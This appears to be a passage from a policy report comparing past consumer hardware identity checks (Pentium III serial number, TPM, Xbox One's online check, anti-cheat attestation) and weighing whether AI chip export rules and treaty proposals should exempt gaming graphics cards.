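In January 1999, Intel announced that every Pentium III processor would have a unique number that software could read. It expected companies to use the number to track their PCs, and online shops to use it to confirm who was buying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, the chip would give its number to any website that asked. Owners could switch this off, but it would come back on whenever they restarted the PC.

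Two privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, called for a boycott of Intel and turned the "Intel Inside" logo into "Big Brother Inside". Within hours, Intel agreed to ship the chips with the serial number switched off. CNN Money's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that the boycott continued because critics thought the switch was inadequate, since a website could refuse entry to anyone who kept the number off. ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), a letter to Intel's chief executive, objected to the feature "whether the default is on or off".

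Oldfield (1999), in *Network*, reported that IBM and Dell were shipping Pentium III computers with the processor serial number disabled, and that a German magazine had found a way to bypass Intel's switch for the number without the owner noticing.

The Chinese government treated the Pentium III's serial number as a security threat. The Register's *China says no to Pentium III, chip IDs and Win98* (1999) relayed a Chinese newspaper report that the information ministry had told domestic PC makers to turn the feature off and government agencies to keep computers with it off the internet. The ministry also passed on the PC makers' view that Chinese products were safest, but admitted that China did not yet have its own processor.

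Intel left the processor serial number out of its next chip, the Pentium 4. In *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette* (McCullagh, 2000), an unnamed Intel source said the gains were too small to "overcome the bad rep it would give us". Officially, Intel denied that privacy groups had forced the decision. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) gave another reason, that Microsoft had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The two explanations are compatible, since Intel had little reason to accept bad publicity for a feature that nobody used.

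The protest had no visible effect on sales. Most of the hundreds of Windows Magazine readers who replied to an informal poll, described in the column *The Scoop*, swore that their next PC would have an AMD processor. Yet Intel (2000) reported record processor shipments for the last quarter of 1999 and a 12 percent rise in revenue for the year, to $29.4 billion. This is only weak evidence that buyers would have tolerated the original plan, because Intel had switched the number off before most of them bought their PCs.

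### Palladium and the TPM

In 2002, Microsoft and Intel planned a protected section of Windows called Palladium. It relied on a small security chip, now called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that let an outside company check what hardware and software a PC had started with. A film studio, for example, could send a film only to PCs running a player that prevented copying.

Anderson (2003), a computer scientist at Cambridge, made the best-known case against trusted computing in *\`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*. He argued that the design made PCs more trustworthy for software and media companies but less trustworthy for PC owners. Owners could turn the chip off, but he expected that by 2008 this would stop so many programs and files from working that it would be impractical for most people. He also imagined an American president with a button that could turn off every PC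 in China. China's internet regulator raised a similar fear about NVIDIA's chips in 2025.

In May 2004, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft was shelving the project, by then renamed NGSCB, because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for it. Mario Juarez, the manager who had told CRN this, then insisted that the project was "alive and kicking", according to eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004). A year later, Schoen (2005), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the next version of Windows would not support remote attestation, the feature that critics feared most. Microsoft cited developers' lack of interest, though public criticism may also have contributed.

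The TPM chip stayed in PCs because Microsoft found a use for it that helped owners. Windows could encrypt the whole hard drive with a key that the TPM protected, so a thief could not read the drive in another computer. Schoen thought this was worthwhile but wanted an "owner override", which would let owners decide which rules the chip enforced. An export check could not include an override, because a smuggler would use it to get around the check.

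### The Xbox One's daily check

When Microsoft unveiled the Xbox One in May 2013, it planned to require the console to connect to its servers at least once every 24 hours, even if the owner only played games from discs, and to restrict the resale of those discs. Roese and Meagher, in a business-school case study, note that players were already wary because *SimCity*, which needed a constant connection, had a disastrous launch that year. The Register (2013) recalled that Don Mattrick, who ran the Xbox business, made things worse by suggesting that people who did not want to be online should buy the older Xbox 360. Sony then announced that its PlayStation 4 would have neither restriction and would cost $100 less.

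Microsoft gave in and dropped the Xbox One's daily online check on June 19, 2013, five months before the console went on sale. Chester (2013) reported in *Microsoft abandons Xbox One online check and game sharing restrictions* that owners would have to go online once to set up the console, but never again to play from a disc. No customer ever used a console with the daily check, so its cost to Microsoft can't be measured from sales or refunds.

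Owners also lost a feature Microsoft had planned, which would have let them share their games with up to ten people. Kotaku Australia imagined how differently the announcement might have gone if the company had started with that feature. Better marketing might have helped, but players would still have had to give up offline play and unrestricted resale for a benefit they had never tried.

### Windows 11's security chip

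When Microsoft released Windows 11 in 2021, it required a recent version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects encryption keys and sign-in details. The requirement does not by itself send the owner's identity to anyone, and the PC works offline. The main complaint was about cost, because many working PCs did not qualify for the upgrade.

Microsoft kept the requirement, and most owners eventually complied. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) reports that Windows 11 took five years to pass 70 percent of Windows PCs. Gamers were no more resistant: Hales's *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam* (2026) reports that it was past the same mark among them in June 2026. Windows 11 reached a billion users in 1,576 days, slightly faster than Windows 10, which took 1,706, according to TweakPC's *Windows 11 knackt die Milliarde und bleibt trotzdem eines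 der unbeliebtesten Windows*.

Many of these people ended up with the chip because they ran out of alternatives. 黑白 (2026), in *微软用尽招数 Win10用户就不升级！还有人彻底裸奔运行*, gives figures for business PCs from the software company Lansweeper. Windows 10's share was about 50 percent in early 2025, about 40 percent when regular support ended that October, and 17 percent by summer 2026. Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributes the recent switching mainly to the rising price of staying on Windows 10. Others bought a new PC that already had the chip and may never have heard of it.

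A minority of PC owners still refuse identity checks in hardware. In June 2026, Microsoft extended Windows 10 support into 2027, and 68 percent of respondents to a Windows Central poll said they would stay with Windows 10 (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer*). Readers who vote in such polls are likely to feel more strongly than most, as the 1999 Intel poll also suggests.

### Checks against cheating in online games

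The game publisher EA requires PC players of *Battlefield 6* to turn on Secure Boot, which makes it harder for a cheat to load before Windows does. Despite this requirement, more than 300,000 people were playing at once on Steam in the first days of the public test, according to Checkpoint Gaming's *Cheaters plague Battlefield 6 Open Beta despite new Secure Boot protections* (2025).

In a *Battlefield 6* forum post by EA_Leeuw, one of its community managers, EA reported that the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5 to 92.5 percent during the game's test. Part of that rise could have come from players without Secure Boot giving up on the game. After launch, 1.5 percent of PC players still could not turn it on, and one of the game's developers admitted that it "sucks" to lock people out, according to OpenCritic's *Battlefield 6 Dev Says "It Sucks" Some People Can't Play*.

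In return, players got more matches without cheaters, by EA's own measure. The share rose from 93.1 percent at the start of the test to nearly 98 percent at the end. EA was also improving its detection software at the time, so the gain can't all be credited to Secure Boot. Checkpoint Gaming still found cheaters in the game within days.

Activision's *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* has required both Secure Boot and a TPM since its launch in 2025. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) announced that Microsoft's servers would verify each PC, and that players whose PCs failed could use only one playlist in each of two games. Some honest players fail because of a fault in AMD's TPM software, which they can fix with an update. Microsoft had left this kind of check, called remote attestation, out of Windows in 2005. In 2003, Anderson had mentioned stopping cheats in games as a possible use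 for it.

Riot Games, which makes *Valorant*, offers less intrusive anti-cheat software to players whose PCs pass security checks. The software normally starts with the PC and keeps running, but Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026) reports that a PC that passes six checks can load it only when needed.

A Windows feature planned for general release in 2027 will make such checks easier for other companies to adopt. It combines eight security conditions into a single pass-or-fail result that any program can request (Killian, 2026, *Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC*).

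Players can avoid these checks by leaving Windows, but they lose access to some games. Valve's Steam Machine, a console-like PC that runs Linux, cannot run *Battlefield*, *Valorant* or *Call of Duty* (Homola, *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*, 2026). Linux players may eventually face similar requirements, since Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) sets out system requirements for a stronger Linux version of the company's anti-cheat software.

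### What separated the checks that lasted

| Check | Benefit to the owner | Way to opt out | Who receives data | Offline use | Alternative without it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III number | Almost none | Yes, but websites could insist | Any website that asked | Yes | AMD processors | Intel dropped it |
| Palladium's attestation | Few programs to use it | Yes, but programs could insist | Software and media companies | Mostly | Older Windows, Mac, Linux | Microsoft left it out |
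| Xbox One's daily check | Game sharing | No | Microsoft | 24 hours at most | PlayStation 4 | Microsoft dropped it |
| Windows 11's TPM | Encryption, safer sign-in | Stay on Windows 10 | Nobody, from the requirement alone | Yes | Windows 10, Mac, Linux | Microsoft kept it |
| Anti-cheat checks | Fewer cheaters | Play something else | Game companies, sometimes Microsoft | Matters little for online games | Other games | Spreading |

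Owners could opt out of the Pentium III's serial number, but critics expected websites to make it compulsory in practice, and Intel dropped it. Microsoft also dropped the Xbox One's check, despite promising users a benefit from it. Competition had more influence when switching was easy. A player choosing a new console in 2013 could pick Sony's at no extra cost, while someone whose friends all play *Call of Duty* gains little from switching to a different game.

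The companies' own interests also explain much of how they responded to complaints. Intel earned nothing from its processor serial number and had no reason to defend it. Cheaters drive away paying customers, so EA and Activision have a strong reason to keep their checks despite complaints.

A hardware check can survive without benefiting the product's owners, provided that it is easy to overlook, hard to avoid and profitable for the manufacturer. Printer cartridges are an example. Anderson explains that printer makers have put chips in cartridges since 1996 so that the printer can reject refilled ones or those from other companies. Owners pay more for ink and get nothing in return, yet the chips are still common. Buyers often discover the restriction only after they have the printer, and many rival printers have it too. The check also takes place inside the machine and doesn't require any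 report about the owner.

### A gaming card with an export check

A national security check on gaming cards would do badly on most of these points. It would give owners nothing, and they could not opt out. NVIDIA would receive the data, perhaps along with BIS. NVIDIA would have no more reason to defend the feature than Intel had, unless accepting it allowed the company to sell faster cards in more countries. If a law required the check, NVIDIA could not drop it to calm its customers, who would have to complain to Congress instead.

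The best argument that owners would accept a check is that most would never notice it. In The Register's *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips*, an anonymous Intel chip designer said that the generation of processors before the Pentium III already had serial numbers. If so, millions of people had bought those chips without complaint, and people objected only when Intel proposed to let websites read the number. A gaming card whose secret key was used only when an investigator plugged the card in would be more like those earlier chips than the Pentium III.

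Buyers of the fastest cards also have few alternatives. AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT has less than half the total processing performance (TPP) of an RTX 5090 and half the memory. Many of these buyers already let *Call of Duty* verify their PCs. People who pay $7,000 for a card, and in some shops sign an export declaration, are unlikely to give it up over a location check that runs in the background.

NVIDIA could also offer owners modest benefits in return, though more than the Pentium III serial number offered. The signed reply that identifies a card to an investigator could show a second-hand buyer that the card is genuine, which would be useful because fraudsters sell cards with plastic processors. It could help to identify stolen cards too.

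The first reason to doubt that PC owners would accept an identity check is that it could not be kept quiet. Congress has debated chip tracking in public since 2025. NVIDIA has promised customers that its GPUs contain no back doors, so an unannounced check would look like a broken promise if an owner discovered it. In 1999, Edward Markey, a senior Democrat in Congress, objected to Intel's processor serial number within days, and an Arizona state senator proposed banning the processor that carried it. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act exempts gaming cards, so supporters of a check would first have to persuade Congress to drop the exemption.

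Buyers who object to the check could use older cards for years, just as people avoided Windows 11 by staying on Windows 10. The RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s already sold would have no check, and their resale value would probably rise. Microsoft could push people off Windows 10 by ending security updates. NVIDIA could stop updating drivers for old cards, but that would anger far more customers than the check itself.

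A US law could also cover AMD and Intel, so that buyers could not avoid the identity check by choosing another American brand. But it could not bind Chinese companies such as Moore Threads, which already sell gaming cards. When the Chinese government objected to Intel's processor serial number in 1999, it had no Chinese processor to recommend instead. Now it could cite the check as a reason to direct buyers to Chinese cards, even if they are slower.

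The check could lock out more people by mistake than its designers expect. EA had a support team and a strong incentive to get *Battlefield 6* players online, yet 1.5 percent of them still could not turn on a standard Windows security feature. If the same share of 10 million card owners could not get a check to work, 150,000 people would be affected through no fault of their own. Players tolerated the problem partly because the game was new and they could play something else, but people whose existing cards stopped working would be much angrier.

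Reactions would probably depend on the design of the check. Most owners would tolerate a key that transmits no data, though privacy groups might not. A check that reports a card's location would draw more opposition, but buyers of the fastest cards would probably still buy them, at least in the United States. A card that stopped working after too long offline would repeat the Xbox One's mistake, even if the limit were six months instead of a day, because owners could no longer be sure that something they had paid for would keep working.

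## Deciding whether to exempt gaming cards from AI chip rules

Rules on AI chips can treat gaming cards in four ways:

- exempt all of them
- exempt them, but limit how many can work together and watch bulk sales
- cover only the cards above a technical line
- cover all of them

US export law takes the third approach, with a performance threshold that only the fastest gaming cards exceed. Covering all gaming cards would be a huge task. NVIDIA alone shipped about 40 million graphics boards in 2025. BIS had a budget of $191 million when IAPS studied it, which is less than $5 for each of those boards.

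Whether to exempt gaming cards depends on what the rule is for. The cards are bad at training leading models but good at running small ones, so an exemption can do little harm to a rule meant to limit the training of leading models and still defeat one meant to limit the use of small models.

### The argument for exemption

The fullest argument for an exemption comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They imagine an international agreement under which data-center AI chips carry a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how the chip was used. They think governments could probably leave gaming cards out, for these reasons:

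1. The world has too few powerful gaming cards for anyone to stockpile enough of them.
2. Intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would quickly notice a state or large company that tried.
3. Small malicious groups could still get cards, but not the weights of powerful models, because the protected chips would keep those secure.
4. Governments could not practically recall the cards already sold, so restricting new ones would barely hamper such groups.
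5. Restrictions would therefore cost more in administration, lost trade and reduced access to computing than they gained.

The claim that gaming cards are too few to matter holds up well if the concern is leading models. On the middle estimate, all the RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s ever sold match about 1.3 million H100s in rated speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Even if each of those chips were only as fast as an H100, all the gaming cards together would add 6 percent to their computing power, and the share one buyer might gather would add 0.3 percent. The claim is weaker for a country short of chips. On the high estimate, a stockpile would add more than a quarter to the AI computing power inside China.

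The chance of noticing a stockpiler depends on the size of the purchase. Board partners would almost certainly notice an order for 100,000 RTX 5090s, but they might not notice one for 1,000. The inspections that Aarne and Petrie rely on do not exist yet, and without them, detection has been poor even for data-center GPUs. Publicly alleged diversions add up to less than half of what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled into China. Noticing a buyer also may not stop the chips from getting through. C4ADS (2026) found restricted chips still reaching China although the importer Megaspeed was already under US scrutiny.

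Another way to catch a stockpiler is to find the finished cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most undisguised data centers down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. They cite a program that recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of these, so this is weak evidence about small sites. Gaming cards use more power than data-center GPUs for the same work, which makes them easier to find. About 17,000 RTX 5090s draw 10 megawatts but have the training speed of only about 3,700 H100s. But a thousand 5090s draw less than 0.6 megawatts, and air conditioning for that load looks much like a supermarket's or a hotel's.

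The third claim is the weakest today because it depends on developers keeping powerful models inside protected chips, and several companies publish the weights of strong models.

Aarne and Petrie's conclusion about small groups still holds, because nobody can take back the roughly 3.4 million RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s already sold. Those cards matter much less for stockpiles, because someone who wants 100,000 has to buy mostly new ones or pay many thousands of owners enough to sell. Limits on new sales would therefore still hinder a large buyer.

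Aarne and Petrie argue for the second of the four options, not a blanket exemption. They want governments to make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. NVIDIA's own restrictions partly meet the condition on large-scale use, but no law requires them. The condition on stockpiling is mostly unmet because the law requires so little of distributors.

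One proposal for detecting stockpiling is to ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards went to ordinary consumers. This would be cheap and fairly effective. If a tenth of a distributor's cards go to a stockpiler, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent do, the chance falls to 26 percent. The check would still miss cards that people buy for a stockpiler under their own names and addresses.

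They also mention a small tax on general-purpose chips or on fast networking, to favour devices such as game consoles that run only approved software. A tax on fast networking would barely affect gaming cards, which no longer have NVLink, while a tax on general-purpose chips would fall on artists and students who use their cards for more than games.

### Where treaty proposals draw the line

Most proposals for verifying an international AI agreement leave gaming cards out, mainly to avoid intruding on private computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. It does not define "high-end" by today's chips, because consumer products may have today's industrial computing power in a few years. It also counts scattered chips as one cluster if a single organisation controls them, so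 a company could not escape verification by spreading its cards over many buildings.

Scher and Thiergart would borrow the US export criteria, which exclude most GPUs not meant for data centers. But they warn that pooling gaming cards for a large training run, if this is possible, would be a major problem for verification, and that preventing it could seriously harm privacy. Cryptocurrency miners have pooled their machines in this way. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to detect a large pool.

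Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming cards from their study and leave open whether such cards could be used to break an agreement. But they expect the problem to grow, because better training methods reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, and low-communication training makes scattered hardware more useful.

A treaty with a low limit has to deal with gaming cards now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft counts hardware that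 owners can effectively repurpose for AI, which would include the faster gaming cards.

Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Dividing by each card's figures gives the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored:

| Card | Limit by TPP | Limit by memory | Cards allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 37 | 40 | 37 |
| RTX 4090 | 47 | 53 | 47 |
| RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB | 47 | 26 | 26 |
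| RTX 5080 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| RTX 5080 rebuilt with 32 GB | 70 | 40 | 40 |

The memory limit covers rebuilt cards, which US export law does not. The limit is also stricter on gaming cards than it looks, because 37 RTX 5090s train only as fast as about eight H100s.

Few hobbyists own 37 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $259,000 at October 2026 prices. But the draft counts chips kept in one place as a cluster, even if nobody has connected them for AI. Read literally, it would cover a gaming hall with 40 fast PCs or a distributor's warehouse. A real treaty would need exceptions for both.

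Training runs on gaming cards have already exceeded the lower of the two training limits. At the usual six operations per weight per token, training Puro-2B on 96 RTX 5090s took about 1.7 × 10²² operations. Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²², mostly on machines that volunteers contributed over the internet. The draft would count those machines as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to find hundreds of them in private hands.

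The ban's 10²⁴ threshold is harder to reach. A cluster of 1,000 RTX 5090s, costing $7 million, would reach it in about 60 days if each card kept up the speed of those that trained Puro-2B, which is optimistic. An order of that size is small enough to escape notice at most distributors, and under the draft, governments need only make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. If that means one H100-equivalent per chip, monitoring would exclude gaming cards, because an RTX 5090 counts as 0.42.

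Other proposals set looser limits. Two of them in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison start regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, equivalent to about 480 and 4,800 RTX 5090s doing training arithmetic.

#### Whether an exemption can last

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep preventing people from reaching the same level, a limit of 37 cards would have to fall to 12 after one year, four after two and one after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose banning research that reduces the computation needed for training. Without such a ban, their treaty could not exempt gaming cards for long.

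Aarne and Petrie are less worried about cheaper training because the same improvements also help the developers with the most computing power. They expect those developers to stay ahead and use their better models for defence. If they are right, an agreement would need to govern only the leading models of the day, which gaming cards are unlikely ever to train. The main disagreement behind the exemption is whether defences can keep up as a dangerous ability gets cheaper to develop, and the answer may differ between, say, cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government that is unsure should give an exemption a review date.

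### What became of IAPS's recommendations

IAPS made recommendations for the export controls as they stood in 2024. The table compares them with the position in late 2026.

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **For BIS** | |
| Keep the distinction between consumer and data-center chips for now | In force |
| Monitor the flow of gaming cards to countries of concern | No public results |
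| Deny license exceptions to blacklisted companies and their close associates | Partly in force: exporters cannot use NAC for shipments that need a license under part 744, which includes BIS's blacklist |
| Deny exceptions for future cards that are highly suitable for large AI workloads | Possibly in force for the RTX 5090, if the April 2025 letter covers it |
| Make proper customer checks a condition of an exception | Partly in force: NAC requires a purchase order and a named end user |
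| **For GPU makers** | |
| Void the warranty of cards used in data centers in countries of concern | Partly: MSI says diverted cards lose their warranty |
| Publicly refuse support and updates to those users | No known commitment from NVIDIA |
| Avoid distributors likely to supply data centers | Unclear: NVIDIA cut its list of approved customers in Asia, apparently for data-center GPUs |
| Make gaming cards technically more distinct from data-center GPUs | Only for China, with the RTX 5090D and its successor |

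BIS had created the consumer distinction and NAC before the study came out, so this is not a measure of IAPS's influence. IAPS also wanted Congress to raise BIS's budget to $223 million and to make clear that BIS can and must restrict gaming cards if they threaten national security. The latest amendment to the Chip Security Act instead exempts them.

Customer checks are probably the most useful of the recommendations that are only partly in force, because they would cover large orders without inconveniencing people who buy one card. Refusing support would achieve less, because anyone can download NVIDIA's drivers and the company could not easily withhold updates from one group of owners.

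### A marketing test or a technical one

IAPS wanted BIS to replace the marketing test with a technical one eventually, but each kind of test has its own weaknesses.

A marketing test classifies a product by what its maker says it is for. A maker can pass by keeping data centers out of its advertising, even if it knows that many customers will put the cards in servers, though it then gives up open sales to its richest customers. The bigger weakness is that the test doesn't account for what buyers do with the cards. A workshop that fits an RTX 5080 with more memory and a server-style cooler has made a data center product, even though NVIDIA's marketing has not changed.

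A technical test is clearer for exporters, who can calculate from a data sheet whether a chip is covered. Chipmakers get around it by designing chips that fall just under the limit, as NVIDIA did with its cards for China, or by improving whatever the test doesn't measure. Aarne and Petrie defend technical limits by noting that buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. That shift is fair evidence that the new limits covered the right chips, at least until NVIDIA released the H20.

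Technical tests can also cover products that regulators may not have had in mind. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by Georgetown University's research center CSET, found that the chip controls appeared to cover 13 of Intel's Xeon processors, which are CPUs, whether or not BIS intended it. Gaming cards could have the same problem as they get faster. The RTX 5090's TPP is 27 percent higher than the RTX 4090's. If the RTX 5080's successors improve at that rate, the second will exceed the 4,800 TPP threshold, and the controls will cover a much more popular class of card.

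Using both tests works better than using either alone. Under the current US rules, NVIDIA cannot exempt the H100 by calling it a gaming card, and it cannot freely sell the RTX 5080's chip to Chinese data centers. The rules still leave a gap for gaming cards with a total processing performance just under 4,800 and fast or plentiful memory. A published limit on memory bandwidth would narrow that gap, and workshops could not easily modify cards to get around it. A limit on memory capacity would be less reliable because workshops already know how to add memory.

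Neither test accounts for how many chips a buyer has. Ansari points out that export controls rely on someone being able to stop buyers from combining many slower chips, but provide no way to do so. Stopping them requires checks on bulk sales or limits on linking chips together.

Tightening a test also risks stockpiling before the change takes effect. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, plans to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months early, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. At the 2025 rate, about 600,000 RTX 5090s would be sold in six months. BIS should therefore have distributor checks in place before it discusses a lower limit for gaming cards.

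### Choosing by goal

The case for restricting the fastest gaming cards is modest if the goal is to slow a rival's training of leading models. The cards would add little to the computing power a country like China already has, but the rule is already in place and affects few gamers. Extending it to slower cards would affect many more people for a smaller gain.

Limiting a rival's inference is a better reason to restrict gaming cards, because the cards run inference well. A limit on memory bandwidth would serve this goal better than a limit on total processing performance (TPP).

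Sales rules can do little to stop a small group that needs only one card. Ordinary police work and controls on the release of dangerous models are more promising. Under a treaty, inspectors can ignore single cards but have to count large collections of them.

| Goal | Option that fits best | What should change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing a rival state's frontier training | Cover only the fastest cards, and check bulk orders for the next tier | Widen the rule if someone trains a large model on 10,000 or more gaming cards, or if one country is gathering hundreds of thousands. Drop it if the rival can legally buy data-center GPUs in large numbers |
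| Limiting a rival state's inference | Cover cards above a published limit on memory bandwidth | Lower the limit if rebuilt RTX 5080s become common in commercial data centers. Drop it if the rival's own chips become plentiful |
| Stopping small malicious groups | Exempt all gaming cards | Reconsider if a serious threat turns out to need dozens of new cards and older ones cannot do the job |
| Verifying a treaty on large-scale training | Exempt single cards, but count clusters and check bulk sales | Reconsider if a training run on scattered home machines comes close to the treaty's ban, or if cheaper training brings a dangerous model within reach of a few cards |
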